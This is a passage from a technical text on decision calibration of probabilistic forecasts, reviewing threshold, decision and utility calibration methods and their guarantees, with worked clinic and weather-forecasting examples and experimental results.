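Distribution calibration protects every possible user, even one who has a separate action for each forecast. Most real users choose between a few actions, so a seller can name the decisions its guarantee covers and make the forecasts right only for those. This is easier because each decision sorts the forecasts into only a few groups. A clinic that either treats or waits has one group for each action, and its average loss depends only on how often each disease occurs in each group. The seller can then check two large groups instead of thousands of small ones.

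### Decisions that turn on a cutoff

Sahoo and colleagues apply this idea to real-valued outcomes. Their users, like the hospital in the experiments described earlier, choose between two actions, and the loss depends only on the action and on whether the outcome exceeds a cutoff $y_0$. The best response compares $F(y_0)$, the forecast probability of an outcome of at most $y_0$, with a level $\alpha$ that depends on the user's losses. A forecaster is threshold calibrated if

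$$\Pr(F(Y) \le c \mid F(y_0) \le \alpha) = c \quad\text{for every } c,\ y_0 \text{ and } \alpha.$$

Quantile calibration must therefore hold within every group that such a rule could create. Distribution calibration implies threshold calibration, which implies quantile calibration.

Threshold calibration makes the computed loss correct for each of these users. Comparing the groups for two neighbouring values of $\alpha$ shows that quantile calibration also holds among the cases with $F(y_0) = \alpha$. If the forecasts are continuous and strictly increasing, then in these cases $Y \le y_0$ exactly when $F(Y) \le \alpha$, which happens with probability $\alpha$. The forecast probability that $Y \le y_0$ is therefore correct, and the expected loss of each action depends only on that probability.

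Sahoo and colleagues state that threshold calibration is also necessary for correct loss estimates, but this is too strong. Suppose that a quarter of patients get each of these forecasts for the day they leave, with each probability spread evenly over its day:

| Forecast for days 1, 2, 3, 4 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.5 |
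| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 |

For users who each act on their own cutoff, correct loss estimates require only a condition weaker than distribution calibration, which Gneiting and Resin call threshold calibration: $\Pr(Y \le y_0 \mid F(y_0)) = F(y_0)$. A cutoff in the first two days can separate rows 1 and 2 from rows 3 and 4, and a later cutoff can separate rows 1 and 3 from rows 2 and 4. In each of these pairs the average forecast matches the average outcome, so threshold calibration holds and every cutoff user computes the correct loss. But distribution calibration fails, because among patients with the first two forecasts, only 6.25 percent of stays end between the 50 and 60 percent quantiles, instead of 10 percent.

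The recalibration algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Find the $y_0$ and $\alpha$ with the largest threshold calibration error. This error measures how far $F(Y)$ is from uniform among the cases with $F(y_0) \le \alpha$ and among the remaining cases, and adds the two results.
2. Split the cases into these two groups.
3. Fit a separate isotonic quantile curve in each group and apply it to the group's forecasts.

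The algorithm stops when the largest error is at most $\varepsilon$. Each round reduces the squared distance between the forecasts and the true distributions by at least $\varepsilon^2$, so the number of rounds is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

One round is enough in the hospital where patients forecast to stay 0–10 days stay 0 to 5, and those forecast to stay 10–20 days stay 15 to 20. A cutoff of 10 days separates the two forecasts, and a separate curve for each corrects both.

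The bound on the number of rounds assumes either that data are unlimited or that only the error on the recalibration cases matters. It does not guarantee a small error for new patients, although the algorithm did reduce the loss-estimation gap on test data in the earlier experiments. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that an accurate loss estimate does not guarantee a good decision. For example, a forecaster that gives every patient the overall distribution of stays is threshold calibrated, so the algorithm would leave it unchanged.

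### Any decision between a few actions

Zhao and colleagues limit the number of actions instead of the kind of loss. A forecaster is decision calibrated for $K$ actions if the computed loss equals the incurred loss for every loss function with $K$ actions and every rule that is the best response for some such loss function. The no-regret guarantee is then that a user's best response incurs no more loss than any other rule in this set. With $K = 2$, the guarantees cover both clinics and any other clinic that chooses between treating and waiting, whatever its losses.

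There are infinitely many loss functions to check, but two facts simplify the task. First, for a given rule, the loss function with the largest gap depends only on the average forecast error in each action's group. Second, an action's expected loss is a weighted sum of the forecast probabilities, so the forecasts that give two actions equal expected loss form a flat boundary. Best responses therefore divide the simplex, the set of all possible lists of probabilities, into at most $K$ flat-sided pieces.

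As before, let $e_Y$ be the list with a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 elsewhere. The forecaster is decision calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if

$$\sum_{a=1}^{K} \bigl\|\mathbb{E}\bigl[(e_Y - F)\,\mathbf{1}\{F \text{ is in piece } a\}\bigr]\bigr\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

for every such partition. The loss-estimation gap is then at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of the loss function, measured by the largest root sum of squares of any action's losses. Testing for decision calibration amounts to searching for the linear classifier that best exposes the errors.

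Take the earlier forecaster with four diseases and the forecasts A, B, C and D, each of which gave one disease a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2. A doctor prescribes the drug that works only against diseases 1 and 3 if its forecast chance of working exceeds one half. This puts A and C in one group and B and D in the other:

| | Average forecast | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A and C: prescribe | 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.40, 0.10 |
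| B and D: withhold | 0.20, 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.10, 0.40 |

For this partition, the sum in the condition is 0.16. The recalibration loop corrects such errors as follows.

1. Find the partition with the largest sum, and stop if it is at most $\varepsilon$.
2. In each piece, subtract the average forecast from the actual frequencies.
3. Add this difference to every forecast in the piece, adjust the results if necessary so that they are still valid probabilities, and return to step 1.

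Applying one update to the doctor's partition changes forecast A from (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.35, 0.25, 0.30, 0.10), and C to (0.15, 0.25, 0.50, 0.10). Both now give the drug a 65 percent chance of working, which is its actual success rate in the group. The doctor previously expected to choose wrongly for 40 percent of all patients and now expects to do so for 35 percent, which is correct. The squared error also falls by 0.025.

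Each update lowers the squared error, which can't fall below zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop ends and that the number of rounds is at most proportional to $K/\varepsilon^2$. With $N$ labelled cases and $C$ classes, the error in estimating the sum is at most proportional to $K^{3/2}C/\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Keeping this bound the same takes four times as much data when the number of classes doubles, and eight times as much when the number of actions doubles. By contrast, the data needed to test distribution calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes.

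The computation is harder, because finding the worst flat-sided partition can take a very long time when there are many classes. In practice, Zhao and colleagues use soft boundaries, which let a forecast belong partly to several pieces, and search by gradient descent. A large error may still exist even if this search doesn't find one.

### Where the saving comes from

Exact decision calibration, even for only two actions, is no easier to achieve than distribution calibration. If a forecaster issues finitely many forecasts, a flat boundary between the two actions can pass through any one of them and miss the others. Moving the boundary slightly one way or the other gives two partitions that differ only in where they place that forecast. If there is no error in either partition, that forecast must be correct.

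The saving comes from the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If a forecaster issues 92,378 forecasts equally often, an error in one of them has far too small an effect on the sum to exceed a tolerance of 0.01. Decision calibration therefore limits only errors that add up across many forecasts on the same side of a boundary. Errors that change direction at random from one forecast to the next mostly cancel. All of these errors would harm a user with a separate action for each forecast, but they barely affect a user with two actions.

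Each user can also turn decision-calibrated forecasts into distribution-calibrated ones for their own loss function. To do this, the user averages all the forecasts that lead to the same action and replaces each of them with the average. In the example, A and C become (0.25, 0.25, 0.40, 0.10) and B and D become (0.25, 0.25, 0.10, 0.40), which match the outcomes in both groups. The best response does not change, because an action that is best for each of several forecasts is also best for their average. With $K$ actions, at most $K$ different forecasts remain.

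Zhao and colleagues conclude that decision calibration is as good as distribution calibration for users with few actions. This is true of the loss these users expect and incur from the best response, but the averaged forecasts are coarser. The drug works for 80 percent of patients with forecast A and 50 percent of those with forecast C, and a distribution-calibrated version of the original forecaster would show this difference.

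### Tests on skin lesions and photographs

Zhao and colleagues tested the soft version of the loop on HAM10000, the skin-lesion collection, using a network with about 90 percent accuracy. They used about 15 percent of the images for recalibration and 10 percent for testing. For the main experiment, they generated 500 loss functions with three actions, drawing every loss from a normal distribution, and measured the average and the largest loss-estimation gap.

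Both gaps shrank within about five rounds and ended up smaller than after Dirichlet calibration, the matrix method described earlier. All the methods started from temperature-scaled forecasts, which worked better than raw ones. Actual losses fell slightly, accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points and the squared error fell by 0.010. With five actions, the iterative method began to overfit after fewer rounds. In a separate example, a hospital decided whether to treat patients using a medically motivated loss function, and its computed loss almost matched its actual loss after recalibration.

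The ImageNet experiments used 40,000 images to recalibrate standard pretrained networks and another 10,000 to test them, with the number of classes ranging from 10 to 1,000. Recalibration reduced the gap even with 1,000 classes, but with more classes the reduction was smaller and took more rounds, and overfitting was more common. Accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points on average. Dirichlet calibration also reduced the gap with ten classes, but became much worse as the number of classes grew.

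Random loss functions are convenient for testing, but they don't reflect similarities between diseases. A clinic's losses, for example, are similar for all malignant diseases. The comparison with Dirichlet calibration also depends on the set-up, since Dirichlet calibration worked well with 1,000 classes in a later ImageNet experiment, described below.

### When trusting the forecast is the safest choice

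A user who knows only that the forecasts are decision calibrated may wonder whether to act on them as they stand or more cautiously. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) consider every set of outcome frequencies that the calibration guarantee allows, and choose the decision rule whose worst-case average utility is highest.

For a decision-calibrated forecaster, that rule is the best response. Decision calibration requires the average forecast to match the outcomes within each group of forecasts that leads to the same action.

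1. The best response takes a single action in each group, so its average utility depends only on the outcome frequencies in the group. The guarantee fixes these, so its utility is the same in every allowed case.
2. One allowed case is that every forecast is exactly right. No other rule does better than the best response in that case.
3. The worst case for any other rule is at least as bad as that one, so no other rule has a better worst case.

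A decision with $K$ actions needs only $K$ of these conditions. A seller can serve several named users by combining their conditions, and the best response is then the safest rule for each user. If every condition holds only to within $\varepsilon$, the worst case under the best response falls short of the best possible worst case by at most an amount proportional to $K\varepsilon$. Calibrating the forecasts further does not change the safest rule.

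This guarantee is weaker than that of distribution calibration. Suppose the doctor loses 3 by prescribing the drug to someone it does not help and 2 by withholding it from someone it would help. Prescribing is then the better choice when the drug has more than a 60 percent chance of helping. After the update, forecasts A and C both put that chance at 65 percent, so the doctor prescribes to everyone in the group and loses 1.05 per patient on average, as computed. With distribution-calibrated forecasts of 80 and 50 percent, the doctor would withhold the drug from patients with forecast C and lose an average of 0.80 per patient.

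Under decision calibration alone, however, the doctor can't know which forecast is too high. If the true chances were reversed, withholding the drug from patients with forecast C would raise the average loss to 1.55, whereas prescribing to everyone guarantees an average loss of 1.05. Distribution calibration guarantees that no other rule based on the forecasts would have had a lower actual average loss, while decision calibration guarantees only that no other rule has a lower worst-case loss for someone who knows only that the forecasts are decision calibrated.

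### Acting on weaker guarantees

If the forecasts satisfy fewer conditions, the safest rule may be more cautious. Kiyani and colleagues write a guarantee as a list of functions $h_1,\dots,h_k$ with $\mathbb{E}[h_i(F)(e_Y - F)] = 0$ for each. Let $V(p)$ be the highest expected utility available when the outcome probabilities are $p$. For each forecast $F$, the user finds the least favourable probabilities

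$$q^*(F) = \arg\min_p \Bigl\{V(p) + p\cdot\sum_{i=1}^k h_i(F)\,\lambda_i\Bigr\}$$

and takes the best response to $q^*(F)$ instead of $F$. The weights $\lambda_i$ ensure that the least favourable probabilities still satisfy the guarantee on average. The user can find them with standard methods for convex optimization. With no guarantee at all, the rule ignores the forecast and takes the action with the best worst outcome.

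If a seller has calibrated only the average forecast in each of several bins, the safest rule is the best response to the bin's average. Suppose half of the lesions in one bin have a forecast of 0.25 and half have 0.45. If Clinic B, which should treat above 0.4, trusted the forecasts, it would treat only the second half and expect to lose 1.85 per patient. But the seller guarantees only that 35 percent of lesions in the bin are malignant. If none of the lesions with a forecast of 0.45 were malignant and 70 percent of the others were, this rule would lose 4.10. Waiting in every case, which is the best response to the average of 0.35, loses 2.10 however the malignant lesions are split between the two halves.

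Rothblum and Yona earlier derived cautious treatment thresholds for yes-or-no outcomes, but they assumed a limit on the size of the calibration error and minimized regret. Ordinary training can satisfy Kiyani and colleagues' conditions. For example, if a network with a linear last layer has fully minimized its expected squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts.

Kiyani and colleagues used that condition to test the cautious rule on daily bicycle rentals and California house prices. In each case a small neural network forecast the outcome, and the user chose one of three levels of capacity or investment. They measured average utility on ordinary test data and on two artificial versions of the outcomes that satisfied the condition. One version was designed to be worst for the cautious rule, and the other to be worst for the best response.

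| Test outcomes | Bicycles: best response | Bicycles: cautious | Housing: best response | Housing: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst for the best response | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

On ordinary data, caution reduced utility by 2 percent for bicycles and 4 percent for housing. It raised utility by 5 and 7 percent, respectively, when the outcomes were designed to hurt the best response. The results agree with the theory, but they don't show how often a real user would benefit from caution, because the harmful outcomes were artificial.

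### Checking one user's expected utility

A user may care less about having the best rule than about knowing what to expect from the one they use. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, propose a measure for this purpose. Let $u$ be the utility that a user gets by acting on a forecast, and let $v$ be the utility that the forecast leads them to expect. The utility calibration error is

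$$\max_I \bigl|\mathbb{E}\bigl[(u - v)\,\mathbf{1}\{v \in I\}\bigr]\bigr|,$$

where $I$ ranges over all intervals. A small error means that utility is close to what the user expected, on average, both overall and among the cases where they expected a lot or a little, although the error can be large relative to a rare group.

This reduces a problem with any number of classes to a comparison of two numbers per case, and extends the cutoff calibration error described earlier. With $n$ cases, the estimate is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of classes. But the measure does not test whether the user chose the best action. In the group with forecasts A and C, the doctor who needs a 60 percent chance expects to lose 1.05 per patient and does. The utility calibration error is therefore zero, even though using the two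 forecasts better would reduce the loss to 0.80.

Checking a large family of users is harder. For utilities that depend only on the true class, the amount of data needed to estimate every user's error at once grows only roughly in proportion to the number of classes, but finding the user with the largest error can take too much computation. Hegazy and colleagues therefore draw many users at random and plot the distribution of their errors. This method can miss a rare user with a large error.

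They also built a recalibration method that repeatedly finds and corrects the largest error in a chosen family of utilities. For ImageNet, the family contained class-wise calibration and "top-$K$" utilities, which reward the model when the true class is among the $K$ classes it rates most likely. The last column gives the largest utility calibration error in this family, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

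| Method | Brier score | Binned top-class error | Utility calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.228 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.213 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Repeated correction | 0.216 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Repeated correction had the lowest error for the family it targeted, but Dirichlet calibration came close and had a better Brier score. A method that did well for one family did not necessarily do well for another. Vector scaling did best on 1,500 randomly drawn utilities that depend on the rank of the true class, but worst of the recalibration methods on 1,500 that depend on the class itself.

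### Weather forecasts for particular decisions

The same problem arises when choosing between finished models. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared two weather models on simulated decisions in Europe. One, the European weather centre's main ensemble model, simulates the physics of the atmosphere from slightly different starting points. The other, ArchesWeatherGen, is a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Each issued 50 possible futures at a time for dates in 2021, up to 15 days ahead.

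The researchers invented cost functions for three tasks. In the first, a farmer decides whether to protect crops from frost. In the second, an authority decides whether to protect people from heat. In the third, a wind-farm operator promises one of several amounts of power and pays a penalty for any shortfall. For the first two tasks, they varied the critical temperature and the relative cost of the two possible mistakes.

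The two models scored similarly on standard measures for temperature, but their users' costs differed. Fifteen days ahead, farmers with hardy crops had costs up to 15 percent lower with the machine-learning model, while those with crops sensitive to mild frost had costs up to 11 percent higher. For heat protection ten days ahead, the machine-learning model lowered costs by up to 9 percent when the critical temperature was high. Costs differed little for wind power, where the decision depends on almost the whole range of wind speeds, as standard scores also do.

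Raeth and Ludwig also report a cost gap as a measure of decision calibration. For frost, the machine-learning model's gap ranged from 19 percent smaller to 15 percent larger than the other model's across tasks. However, they compared expected and actual costs for each forecast separately and then averaged the absolute differences. This gap is positive even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. When clinic B waits on a calibrated forecast of 0.2, it expects to lose 1.2 but actually loses either 0 or 6, so the average difference is 1.92. Because the measure mixes miscalibration with ordinary uncertainty, the actual costs are better evidence.

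These costs are also limited as evidence because the largest differences come from a grid of many possible tasks, and the researchers judged each model against a different weather record. Still, the reversal between hardy and sensitive crops fits the earlier point that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. A farmer who knows their cost function should use it to compare models.

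### Curved losses and smoothed decisions

With a finite number of classes, the expected loss is always a weighted sum of the forecast probabilities. This no longer holds when a model forecasts only the average of a quantity. For example, an investor who fears extreme losses needs to know more than the average return. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends decision calibration to such users by describing each outcome with $m$ features, chosen so that the loss is approximately a weighted sum of them. The model then forecasts the average of each feature.

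Many kinds of loss need a huge or even infinite number of features. Tang and colleagues prove that if users take exact best responses, any general test of decision calibration needs a number of cases at least proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of features, even with only two actions. A best response can switch abruptly when the forecast changes slightly, which allows many small errors to combine to affect one decision.

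They avoid this by assuming that users randomize. A user takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \times \text{computed loss}}$, so better actions are more likely and actions with similar losses get similar probabilities. For example, suppose clinic B divides its losses by 6 so that they lie between 0 and 1, and uses $\beta = 10$. It would then treat about 3 percent of patients with a forecast of 0.2, although waiting is the best response.

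Under this assumption, the amount of data needed depends on the number of actions and the tolerance $\varepsilon$, but not on $m$. Tang and colleagues' recalibration method does not raise the squared error. By their bounds, halving the tolerance takes 16 times as much data, compared with 64 times for an adapted version of Zhao and colleagues' method. For losses between 0 and 1, regret is at most $2\varepsilon + (\ln K + 1)/\beta$. A larger $\beta$ reduces the second term but brings back the abrupt switching. A hospital may also be unwilling to choose treatments at random, even occasionally.

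### Users outside the named set

Neither guarantee covers a user whose decision the seller did not name. Suppose the seller of the four-disease forecasts stops after the update for the first doctor, and a second doctor has a drug that works only against diseases 1 and 2. The forecast chance that this drug works is 60 percent for patients with forecasts A and B, and 40 percent for the others. The update did not change these chances, but the drug actually works for half of the patients in every group. If the drug is worth prescribing only when its chance of working is above 55 percent, the second doctor prescribes it to half of all patients when nobody should get it.

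Recalibrating for the named users can lead to worse decisions by other users. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a forecast risk of 0.3 and a true risk of 0.3, and the other half have a forecast of 0.7 and a true risk of 0.9. A named user who treats patients with a forecast above 0.2 treats both halves, so they fall in the same group, where the average forecast is too low by 0.1. The update raises the forecasts to 0.4 and 0.8. This reduces the squared error, but a user who treats above 0.35 now wrongly treats the first half, whose true risk is still 0.3.

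A guarantee for everyone with a limited number of actions covers more people than one for named users, but it still excludes anyone who has more actions or whose loss depends on the input. An extreme example is the user in the proof that correct losses require distribution calibration, who repeats the forecast as their action and so has as many actions as there are possible forecasts. For yes-or-no outcomes, a seller can instead aim for a low calibration decision loss, which covers every decision with bounded payoffs. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) analyses a method for this that sorts the forecasts into bins with roughly equal numbers of cases and replaces each forecast with the frequency of "yes" outcomes in its bin.

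An outsider who knows which conditions the forecasts satisfy can compute Kiyani and colleagues' cautious rule, or ask the seller to add their decision to the set. In the example, one more update, based on the second doctor's two groups, sets the second drug's forecast chance of working to 50 percent for every patient. The second doctor then correctly prescribes it to nobody. The update doesn't change any forecast for the first drug, so the first doctor keeps the original guarantee. In general, an update for one user can break another's guarantee, so the seller has to repeat the checks until the forecasts pass for every named user.
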